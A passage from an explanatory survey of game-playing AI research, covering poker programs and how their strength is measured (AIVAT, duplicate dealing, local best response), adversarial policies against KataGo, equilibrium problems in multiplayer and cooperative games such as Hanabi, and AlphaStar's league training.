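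Brown and Sandholm criticised the DeepStack study because its opponents weren't heads-up specialists and because DeepStack's developers hadn't shown that it could beat the best earlier programs. The DeepStack paper gives a reason for not relying on matches between programs, which is that close results can hide large differences in exploitability. Two competition programs, Act1 and Slumbot, were within 20 mbb/hand of each other when they played, yet Act1 was about 1,300 mbb/hand less exploitable when measured with local best response. This partly answers the second criticism but not the first.

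### Fixed stacks and fixed strategies

In all these matches, players started every hand with the same number of chips: 200 big blinds against DeepStack and Libratus, and 100 against Pluribus. Resetting the stacks makes each hand a separate sample of the same game, which simplifies the statistics. Brown and Sandholm also note that 100 big blinds is the standard amount to bring to a table. But in an ordinary game, stacks grow and shrink, and the best strategy changes with them. A player with only 10 big blinds left, for example, often has to choose between going all-in and folding. The matches don't show how well the programs would have handled this.

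None of the programs tried to find and exploit an individual opponent's weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm argue that doing so usually makes a program exploitable itself, and that existing methods for learning an opponent's habits need too many hands to compete with humans outside small games. Libratus used its opponents' bet sizes to decide what to work on overnight, but it generally computed responses that would work against any opponent. The one partial exception was a riskier type of update, which Libratus used only if opponents chose a particular bet size most of the time.

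A fixed strategy also gives humans time to study it. The professionals had 12 days to look for weaknesses in Pluribus, whose strategy did not change, and it still came out ahead. But it might have won more from weaker players by adapting to them, and 10,000 hands is a small number in which to find a subtle weakness.

### How close were they to equilibrium?

None of the three programs had a complete theoretical guarantee during its matches. DeepStack considered too few bets for its theorem to apply. Libratus used an unsafe solving method when it first reached the third round and safe methods after that. Pluribus used unsafe search throughout, but it always searched from the start of the current betting round so that opponents in the search could change their earlier actions in that round. Brown and Sandholm say that searching from the start of the round reduces the risk, and that safe methods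 tend to do worse in practice.

Pluribus has a more basic limitation, because CFR isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium with more than two players. Even an exact equilibrium would offer little protection at a six-player table, where the other players may not be following the same one. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed instead to build a program that consistently beats elite professionals. That is a reasonable aim, but it leaves match results as the main evidence of Pluribus's strength. Other researchers can't easily add to that evidence, because Brown and Sandholm released only pseudocode, citing the risk to commercial poker.

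## How do researchers measure whether a program is stronger than humans?

Researchers can measure whether a program beats strong opponents or how much a perfect opponent could win from it, and the two results can differ widely. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), which tests poker programs against a fixed near-equilibrium opponent, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Always playing rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium player, so a match against that player can't show how exploitable the strategy is. Similarly, a bettor in the first section's betting game averages 0.75 of the pot against the equilibrium caller whether they bluff with every losing hand or with none.

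### How many hands separate skill from luck?

The standard error of an average win rate is the standard deviation of a single hand's result divided by the square root of the number of hands. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) simulated a million hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em with 100 big blinds per player and found a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds (13,000 mbb) per hand.

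Suppose a program's true edge is 50 mbb/hand, a good professional's win rate, and the standard deviation of its results is 13,000 mbb per hand. The program's lead is significant at the 95% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. To have an 80% chance of such a lead, the true edge must be about 2.8 standard errors, which requires (2.8 × 13,000 / 50)², or about 530,000 hands. The four professionals who faced Libratus played 6,000 hands a day between them, so they would need 88 days. After 10,000 hands, the standard error is 130 mbb/hand, and the program has about a 6% chance of a significant lead.

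Detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many hands. With the same standard deviation, the margin of error after 80,000 hands is 90 mbb/hand. That is just below Claudico's loss of 92 mbb/hand, which Burch and colleagues describe as "only on the edge of statistical significance".

### Duplicate dealing

Duplicate dealing removes some of the luck. The organisers deal the same cards at two tables, but the program and the humans swap hands at the second. Suppose the program loses 100 big blinds with two kings against a human's two aces. At the other table, the program holds the aces, and a second human loses only 60 with the kings. The program is 40 big blinds behind over the two hands. That difference reflects how each side played the cards more than who received them. The second human must not know what happened at the first table.

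Some luck remains because the players randomise. A program that bluffs a third of the time may happen to bluff at the table where its opponent won't fold. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) combined duplicate dealing with averaging over all the hands one player could hold. This narrowed the margins of error by roughly 20%, about as much as playing 1.6 times as many hands would.

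### AIVAT

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, adjusts each result for luck using estimates of each situation's value. For every random event, it adds the average estimate over all possible outcomes and subtracts the estimate for the actual outcome. This lowers the result after good luck and raises it after bad luck.

Suppose both players are all-in for 100 big blinds with one public card to come. The program wins with 80% of the possible cards and loses with the other 20%, so it wins 60 big blinds on average. The table shows the adjustment with accurate estimates (100 after a good card, −100 after a bad one) and with poor estimates (50 and −20).

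| Last card | Chance | Actual result | Correction, accurate estimates | Adjusted result | Correction, poor estimates | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 100 | −40 | 60 | −14 | 86 |
| Bad | 20% | −100 | 160 | 60 | 56 | −44 |
| Average | | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Poor estimates remove less luck, but AIVAT remains unbiased. Its correction is the average estimate minus an estimate that has that same average, so the correction averages zero. A player therefore can't improve their expected score by changing their play to suit AIVAT.

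AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices, since the program's strategy gives the probability of each action. The human's choices get no correction because nobody knows their probabilities. AIVAT also averages over all the hands the program might have held, weighting each by how likely the program was to play it that way. This works because the human can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same whichever hand it held.

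In Burch and colleagues' simulation, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation to about 4 big blinds, even though the estimates it used came from a crude abstraction that could not distinguish most cards. At that standard deviation, the match in the calculation above would need about 51,000 hands instead of 530,000. In DeepStack's match against professionals, AIVAT narrowed the margin of error as much as playing 30 times as many hands would have.

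The value estimates that AIVAT uses to adjust for luck must be fixed before anyone sees the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, point out that Pluribus lost chips in its match against five humans and was ahead only after AIVAT's adjustment. Using the published hands, they tuned the estimates to minimize the variance of the adjusted results. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. By tuning the estimates differently, they could make the results appear to prove that any player they tested had won or had lost.

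In the example above, someone who knows that the good card came can change the estimate for the bad card to 1,100. The average estimate then rises to 300, the correction becomes 200, and the hand counts as a win of 300 big blinds. Kim and Sandholm stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct.

### Stopping a match early

Stopping a match as soon as an ordinary 95% confidence interval excludes zero makes it more likely that luck will be mistaken for skill, because each check is another chance for a false result. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated 2,000 matches of up to 5,000 hands in which neither side had an edge, and checked the interval after every hand from the 30th. In 61% of the matches, the interval excluded zero at some point, wrongly indicating that one side was stronger. Half of these false results appeared within 59 hands.

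One method replaces the ordinary confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true win rate. The organiser can then stop the match at any time and still have a valid interval. The estimates AIVAT uses can keep improving during the match, as long as the estimates for each hand depend only on earlier hands.

Li and colleagues tested AIVAT on 71,439 hands played by language models. Measuring the win rate to within one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands without AIVAT as with it, but that margin is 20 times a good professional's edge. The method also relies on an approximation that is more accurate in longer matches, and it wrongly found a winner in 10.4% of simulated matches instead of the intended 5%.

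An exact version saved much less, with a median ratio of 1.37. Its margin of error after t hands is at least 4B ln(2/α)/t, where B is the most a hand can win or lose and α is the permitted error rate. With B at 200 big blinds and α at 5%, reaching a margin of 50 mbb/hand takes at least 59,000 hands, however much luck AIVAT removes. AIVAT's adjusted results might exceed 200 big blinds, which would raise that minimum. Li and colleagues proved a limit on the adjusted results only for Leduc hold'em, a small research game.

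### Ladders, handicaps and novelty

Online games often rank players on a ladder by ratings that rise after wins and fall after losses. Under the Elo system used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%. On a ladder, a program can face many opponents with different styles, and its rating shows what share of the players it outranks. But the rating depends on whom the program meets. If most players on a rock-paper-scissors ladder favoured scissors, a program that always played rock would climb to the top. The best professionals may also play few ladder games or use them to experiment.

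In real-time video games, a program may win because it reacts faster or sees more of the map, even if its strategy is no better. Developers can limit these advantages, as DeepMind did for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar. But a cap only on average actions per minute would still let a program save its actions for one battle and then control its units faster than any human.

Early results can also overstate a program's strength because its opponents haven't yet learned how to beat it, as top players eventually did with the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs. Longer matches and public access give humans more time to find weaknesses, but don't guarantee that they will.

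### Computing the best response exactly

To compute a best response, researchers fix the program's strategy. The program's actions can then be treated as random events with known probabilities, like the deal. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's information sets, it picks the action with the highest average payoff, weighting the possible hidden situations by their probabilities. One pass through the game gives the exact answer, which is practical for limit hold'em but not for no-limit, which is far too large.

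In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues made it practical to compute a strategy's exploitability in five games with 6 to 27 million information sets. The games are liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex (a game of connecting opposite edges of the board) in which players can't see each other's moves. Each computation takes about 30 to 90 seconds.

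They used it to compare seven learning algorithms. Three were policy-gradient methods, which train a neural network to choose actions more often if they did better than expected. These methods also reward some randomness and limit how much the strategy changes at each step. Many researchers believed such general-purpose methods would fail in games with hidden information, because simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies. The other four algorithms were designed for such games. One was ESCHER, the neural version of CFR described earlier, and two others repeatedly train best responses to earlier strategies.

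Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, with three runs per setting, and then ran the best five settings ten more times. In these 7,000 runs, none of the specialised algorithms outperformed the policy-gradient methods. ESCHER did poorly in every game, while two of the other specialised algorithms came close to the policy-gradient methods in some games. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

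This is good evidence that earlier studies tuned the simpler methods badly, perhaps by rewarding randomness too little. It doesn't settle which approach is best in large games, because four of the five games are similar, each run lasted only 10 million steps, and the study left out many variants of the specialised algorithms. Rudolph and colleagues also set out to test a hypothesis that favoured the policy-gradient methods, although they published all their settings and code.

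### Local best response

DeepStack's developers tested their no-limit hold'em program with Lisý and Bowling's local best response, which gives a lower bound on a program's exploitability. The test uses Bayes' rule to track the probability of each hand the program might hold, and estimates the value of each action by assuming that nobody will bet again.

Suppose the pot is 100 and local best response would win 40% of the time if both players checked to the end, so checking is worth 40. It considers betting 100. If the program folds half the time, and local best response wins 30% of the time when called, the bet is worth

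0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 45,

so it bets. Since this is a legal way to play, a true best response must win at least as much on average.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including those that placed second and third in 2016. Each could be exploited for more than 3,180 mbb/hand (thousandths of a big blind per hand), while a player who always folds loses only 750. Most of this loss came from the programs grouping different hands together and treating them as the same. Local best response, the method used to exploit the programs, won at least 2,597 mbb/hand from each even when it could bet only the pot or all-in, sizes that the program's own simplified version of the game almost always included.

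The minimum depends heavily on how the test is set up. With 56 bet sizes in every round, local best response won 619 mbb/hand from one program. It won 5,062 from the same program when it only checked and called in the first two rounds, because it no longer bet before it had much information about the opponent's hand. The test can also miss a weakness. Another program did not group cards but considered only pot-sized and all-in bets. Local best response lost 536 mbb/hand to this program when limited to the same bets, although a full best response with those bets would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403.

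### Trained adversaries and KataGo

Another way to find weaknesses is to train a second program to beat a fixed one. This also gives only a minimum estimate of the fixed program's weakness, because if training fails, it may have no serious weakness or the adversary may have missed one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go has no hidden information, so hidden information can't explain KataGo's weaknesses.

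The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the patched version of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting they estimate is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used 10 million steps per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance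 of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

A single rating can't describe the adversary's strength, because its results against KataGo put it more than 600 Elo points above KataGo, yet it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without computer help. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

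KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. The adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer version using 32 search steps per move. After the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version using 4,096 steps. This extra training took more computing power for each gain in win rate than the original attack, so training KataGo further might eventually make it impractical to exploit.

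Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest that CFR or training against a varied population might defend better than ordinary self-play. The poker results show that CFR alone is not enough, because the programs that lost thousands of mbb/hand to local best response had also learned their strategies by solving simplified versions of the game.

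## Why does self-play lose its guarantees with more players or shared interests?

A program that learns a two-player zero-sum game by playing itself can use its half of the equilibrium against anyone. This works because all equilibria of such a game give a player the same average payoff, and their strategies are interchangeable, so Ann's strategy from one equilibrium and Bob's from another also form an equilibrium. Both properties follow from the minimax guarantee. If Ann's strategy wins at least v on average against anyone and Bob's holds anyone to at most v, she averages exactly v when they play each other, and neither can gain by switching.

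Both properties can fail when the players' interests coincide. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses a game in which two players each choose A or B and both earn a point if they match. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, as is both choosing B. If Ann has learned A by playing against herself and Bob has learned B, each plays an equilibrium strategy, but they earn nothing. Both choosing at random is a third equilibrium, in which each player earns only half a point on average.

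Game theorists call the choice among equilibria the equilibrium selection problem, and learning doesn't always solve it well. Suppose two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt a stag together, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and hunting hare always earns 3. Both hunting stag is the better equilibrium. But a learner whose partner still acts at random expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so both learn to hunt hare. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes this as a general tendency of noisy independent learners to favour the safer equilibrium over the higher-payoff one.

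### The Lemonade Stand game

The same trouble arises with three players even if the total payoff is fixed. In the Lemonade Stand game, three players each put a stand at one of twelve places around an island, spaced like the hours on a clock. Customers go to the nearest stand. A player alone at a place earns a dollar for each step to the next stand in both directions. Two players at the same place earn $6 each and the third earns $12, and three at the same place earn $8 each, so the total is always $24.

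Spacing the stands evenly, at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, is an equilibrium that pays each player $8, but so is any rotation of it. Suppose Ann takes 12 from the 12-4-8 equilibrium, Bob takes 1 from 1-5-9, and Carol takes 2 from 2-6-10. Bob is between the others and earns $2, the least possible, while Ann and Carol earn $11 each.

Other equilibria split the money unevenly. If Ann sets up at 12 and Bob at 6, Carol earns $6 wherever she goes, and Ann and Bob share the other $18. A player who picks a place at random every night averages at least $6 whatever the others do. No player can guarantee more, because the other two can set up opposite each other.

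*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) reports on contests in 2009 and 2010 in which programs from nine teams played matches of 100 rounds. In an earlier trial, a program that never moved had beaten a variety of sophisticated ones. Two programs stood opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in the first contest and 96.7% in the second, compared with 22.9% for random play. So programs with different designers can settle on an equilibrium if they have many rounds in which to react to each other, but a program that meets strangers for a single round has no chance to do this.

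### Shifting winnings between opponents

In three-player poker, one player's choice between equally good strategies can decide which of the other two loses. Three-player Kuhn poker has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts in one chip and receives a card, and there is one round of betting with a single bet of one chip. In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) ran a version of CFR from different random starting points, noticed a pattern in the solutions, and proved that a family of strategies are equilibria.

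In all of these equilibria, the first player begins by checking. The second player may then bluff with the two lowest cards up to a quarter of the time. As in the first section's betting game, these bluffs break even, but here they move chips from the first player to the third. The table gives average winnings in thousandths of a chip per hand. The last column combines a second player's strategy from one equilibrium with a third player's strategy from another.

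| Player | Equilibrium, no bluffs | Equilibrium, most bluffs | Strategies from different equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −20.8 | −31.3 | −20.8 |
| Second | −20.8 | −20.8 | −31.3 |
| Third | 41.7 | 52.1 | 52.1 |

The first player has only one strategy in this family, so they can't respond to the bluffs by switching. In the last column, the second player bears the loss instead, although all three players are still following equilibrium strategies. Their combination of strategies is not an equilibrium, because the second player could gain by switching.

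In heads-up poker, taking turns in each seat protects an equilibrium player from losing on average, but this protection fails with three players. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol rotate, with Bob always acting after Ann and Carol after Bob. If nobody bluffs in the second seat, all three break even over a full rotation. If only Bob bluffs there, as often as the equilibria allow, he still breaks even, but Ann loses about 3.5 thousandths of a chip per hand to Carol, even though every hand is in equilibrium. Ann could bluff from the second seat too, but that would only move chips from Carol to Bob.

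*Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) found the same freedom in an even smaller poker game when the pot is large enough. Players can shift only small amounts this way in these games, and nobody has measured how much they could shift in six-player hold'em.

### What learning still guarantees

Equilibria are also harder to compute in games that aren't two-player and zero-sum. In two-player zero-sum games, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game. With three or more players, or with two players whose interests aren't completely opposed, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method. Even approximate equilibria are intractable in general. These are worst-case results, so a particular game may still be easy to solve.

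Simple learning rules may never settle. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. These averages approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that they need not in other games. In one version of his example, Ann and Bob each choose 1, 2 or 3. Ann scores a point if they choose the same number. Bob scores a point if his number is the next one after Ann's, with 1 following 3. Otherwise neither scores. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

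If both start with 1, Bob soon switches to 2. Once Bob has played 2 more often than 1, Ann follows, then Bob moves on to 3, and so on round the circle. Each run is longer than the one before, by a factor that approaches 1.47. The latest run always makes up nearly a third of all the rounds so far, so the averages never settle. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* also discusses theorems that rule out guaranteed convergence to Nash equilibrium for "uncoupled" learning, in which players adjust without using each other's payoffs.

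Regret minimisation still has a guarantee in these games. Regret matching drives a player's average regret to zero in any game, whatever the other players want. If every player uses it, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over combinations of actions from which no player would gain, on average, by always taking one fixed action instead.

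Obeying a traffic light is an example of a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver gets 1 for going while the other stops and 0 for stopping, and each gets −10 if they crash. A light that lets one driver go, chosen at random each time, gives each an average of 0.5. If the other driver obeys the light, always going would average −4.5 and always stopping would give 0, so neither driver gains by switching to a fixed action. Without the light, if each driver independently goes half the time, they crash a quarter of the time and average −2.25, so either would do better by always stopping.

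Programs that learn together can correlate their actions without an outside signal, because they react to the same history. That correlation disappears when a program plays its average strategy against opponents it didn't train with. Losing the correlation does no harm in two-player zero-sum games, because the two separate average strategies already form an equilibrium. With more players, as MacQueen and Wright point out, the separate averages may not be an equilibrium even if they all come from the same training run.

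### Conventions in Hanabi

In fully cooperative games, self-play finds strong teams, but the players may depend on private conventions. Researchers have studied this mostly with Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try together to play cards of five colours, each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. Players can use a limited supply of hints to point out, for example, all the blue cards in a partner's hand.

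Hints are scarce, so partners benefit from giving them extra meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting blue to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. Another pair might use red for the same message, and the rules favour neither colour.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play learns to pull one of the nine, but two separately trained players match only a ninth of the time, for an average reward of 0.11. Strangers do best by pulling the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

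Their remedy, other-play, trains each player with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. Self-play looks for the strategy π that scores best with itself, while other-play looks for the one that scores best on average with φ(π), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways to permute the five colours. A convention that blue means "play the leftmost card" then fails in training, because the partner may see the blue cards as red. In the lever game, shuffling the nine identical levers makes the tenth the best choice.

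Hu and colleagues trained 12 programs with each of four methods and paired every program with the others trained the same way. Some versions also learned to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
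| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

They then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best other-play program and one with a strong self-play program. Two different people played each deck, one with each program. The humans averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and used up all three mistakes in 45% of games. With the self-play program, they averaged 9.15 points and used up all three mistakes in 85% of games. The other-play program did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

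The difference is unlikely to be luck, but 20 games with one program of each kind is a small test. Both programs also did much worse with people than with other programs, so good scores with other programs don't guarantee good scores with people. The self-play program, for example, averaged 20.99 with versions of itself that differed only in their random starting point.

Other-play also leaves some private conventions in place. One program used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", which still works however the colours are shuffled. The designer also has to supply the symmetries, which are computationally hard to find in an unfamiliar game. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) uses learned symmetries that go beyond relabelling.

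Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoid symmetries. The first-level player learns to play with a partner who acts at random, the second with the first, and so on, so the meaning of a hint builds on what it literally reveals. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got results competitive with other-play, including when paired with a program that imitates humans.

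Progress in coordinating with people is hard to measure because tests with people are slow and expensive. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained models on a large set of human games to stand in for human partners. They host these models so that everyone faces the same test, and have released only 3,079 human games for training. They still describe coordination with humans as a significant open challenge.

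### When self-play works anyway

Self-play has nonetheless produced strong programs, such as Pluribus, for games where it has no guarantee. MacQueen and Wright look for features of a game that would explain this. They start with games that split into separate two-player contests, each with a fixed total payoff, where a player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from each contest. In these games, the average strategies from regret minimisation do form a Nash equilibrium.

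With more than two players, playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't by itself protect a player from new opponents. Suppose Bob and Carol can each attack the other or attack Ann, and Ann can relax or defend. A successful attack moves one point from the victim to the attacker, so Bob and Carol's attacks on each other cancel out. It is an equilibrium for Ann to relax while Bob and Carol attack each other, because if Bob alone switched to attacking Ann, he would win a point from her but lose one to Carol. If both attack Ann, they gain a point each and she loses two, whereas she would have lost none by defending.

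The second condition is therefore that an equilibrium of the whole game must also be nearly an equilibrium in each two-player contest. Suppose a player could gain at most γ by deviating in any one contest, and the split into contests misstates payoffs by at most δ. With n players, a strategy learned in self-play then earns at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ less against new opponents than in training. In the example, γ is 1, δ is 0 and n is 3, so the bound is two points, which is exactly what Ann loses.

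MacQueen and Wright tested this on three-player Leduc hold'em, using 900 runs of CFR+ from random starting strategies. In the part of the game that these strategies reached, γ averaged 0.004 and δ averaged 0.009. The resulting bound averaged 2.5 times the largest loss they measured when strategies from different runs played each other. Both values were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, as expected for a game that depends on conventions. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players of multiplayer hold'em also stay in a part of the game that is close to a set of two-player contests, but the game is too large to check. The conjecture is plausible because most hands between good players come down to two people after the first betting round.

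*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) extends the theory to games of this kind with a fixed number of stages. Its algorithm adds a small reward for randomness and updates all players at once, and the latest strategies approach a Nash equilibrium without averaging. Halving the error takes roughly twice as many iterations. The proof assumes that everyone knows the rules and payoffs and sees the others' current strategies. In versions with no fixed end, finding an equilibrium whose strategies don't change over time is PPAD-hard.

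The other favourable case is potential games, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player changes strategy. Games where all players share one payoff, such as Hanabi, are potential games. Whether regret matching reaches Nash equilibria in potential games had been an open question for two decades. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, proved that the version used in CFR+, which resets negative regret totals to zero, gets within ε of an equilibrium in a number of iterations at most proportional to 1/ε⁴. Ordinary regret matching can take exponentially long, even with two players who share one payoff, because the regret total for the one good action may stay negative for most of that time. Neither result determines which equilibrium the players will reach,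 so two teams that train separately can both converge and still fail to understand each other's hints.

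## How did programs reach the top level in StarCraft II and Dota 2?

StarCraft II and Dota 2 each have two sides, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so most of the problems of Hanabi and three-player poker don't arise. The main obstacle is the size of the games. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of steps in a game, so it can't store regrets for every situation. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for Dota 2, instead used the policy-gradient reinforcement learning methods described earlier. This training approximates a best response to the opponents the program trains against, so the choice of opponents matters a great deal.

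### Going round in circles

The simplest opponent is the program's own latest version, but this kind of self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as in the first section's betting game. DeepMind's project summary, *AlphaStar* (2019), attributes the problem to forgetting. A rock-paper-scissors program that learns to beat its latest version forgets how to beat earlier ones, so it moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call a game non-transitive if strategy A can beat B and B can beat C, but A doesn't beat C. StarCraft II has many such cycles because each type of army is strong against some types and weak against others.

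Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, avoids this by responding to the average of past play. Suppose a player trains against itself this way, starts with rock, and changes its move only when another is strictly better. After one rock and one paper, paper is still best, because it earns 0.5 on average and scissors earns 0. The player switches to scissors only after playing paper 3 times. It then plays scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on.

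The player still cycles forever, but each run makes up a smaller share of the total. The 30th run, for example, is 87 of 1,306 rounds, or about 7%. The overall frequencies therefore approach one third each, unlike those in Shapley's cycle from the previous section.

### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

In this example, fictitious play finds paper three times before it tries scissors. The double oracle algorithm avoids such repetition by keeping a short list of strategies for each player. It computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to these strategies, adds each player's best response from the full game to the list, and repeats. When no best response earns more than the current equilibrium, that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

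In a game like StarCraft II, nobody can compute exact best responses or payoffs. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) for such games. PSRO keeps a population of policies and a meta-strategy, which gives the probability of choosing each policy. In each round, reinforcement learning trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the meta-strategy. PSRO then adds the new policy to the population, plays the policies against each other to fill in a table of average payoffs, and computes a new meta-strategy from the table.

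The table works through PSRO on rock-paper-scissors, starting with only rock and using the equilibrium of each small game as the meta-strategy.

| Population | Meta-strategy | Best response | Best response earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any move | 0 |

In the second row, paper beats rock and ties with itself, so rock is never worth playing in the small game. Once scissors is added, each policy beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the equilibrium is to play each one a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mixture, so the process stops.

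Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are special cases of PSRO with different meta-strategies. Always picking the newest policy makes the program cycle through the same strategies. Picking all past policies equally often gives fictitious play, and using the equilibrium gives double oracle.

A policy that trains only against the equilibrium can miss strategies the equilibrium leaves out. In the second row of the table, the new policy trains only against paper, so it learns nothing about playing against rock. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the population a minimum probability. PSRO also takes a lot of computation. With ten policies per player, the payoff table has 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five. Each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game, and in the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, the population must include every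 strategy. Researchers still publish new versions, such as *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses language models to write the policies as code.

### Neural fictitious self-play

Fictitious play needs the average of all past strategies, which is hard to store when each strategy is a neural network. Heinrich and Silver (2016) solved this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* by giving each player two networks. The first uses reinforcement learning to learn a best response to the other players. The second approximates the average of the player's past best responses by learning to imitate them.

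If a player used only its average strategy, it would produce no new best responses for the average network to imitate. Each player therefore used the best-response network in 10% of games and the average network in the rest. The memory for imitation held a random sample of all past best responses, so that each counted equally. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent ones, learning diverged.

In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, the method approached an equilibrium, while ordinary reinforcement learning did not. Heinrich and Silver also report that in limit hold'em the method played almost as well as the best programs of the time, which relied on hand-made card abstractions.

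### AlphaStar learns from human games

In a one-on-one StarCraft II match, each player picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and loses if all their buildings are destroyed. A match takes about ten minutes. Players see enemy units only when their own units are near enough.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). They first trained a network for each race to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined the networks on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. With imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of players on the game's official ladder.

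Reinforcement learning from scratch would struggle to discover many good strategies. For example, a program that had learned to fight well with ground units would at first handle aircraft badly and lose, so training would discourage aircraft before the program learned to use them. AlphaStar therefore used human data throughout its training. Training penalised it when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network, so it is an example of human-regularised play. In some training games, it also earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, which included the first 20 units and buildings the human made.

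### The league

DeepMind found fictitious self-play insufficient, even with imitation. Its solution was a league of 12 learning programs, which regularly added frozen copies of themselves as opponents. By the end, the league had produced almost 900 players. There were three kinds of learner:

- The three main agents, one per race, trained to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past players of all kinds. The remaining 15% were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
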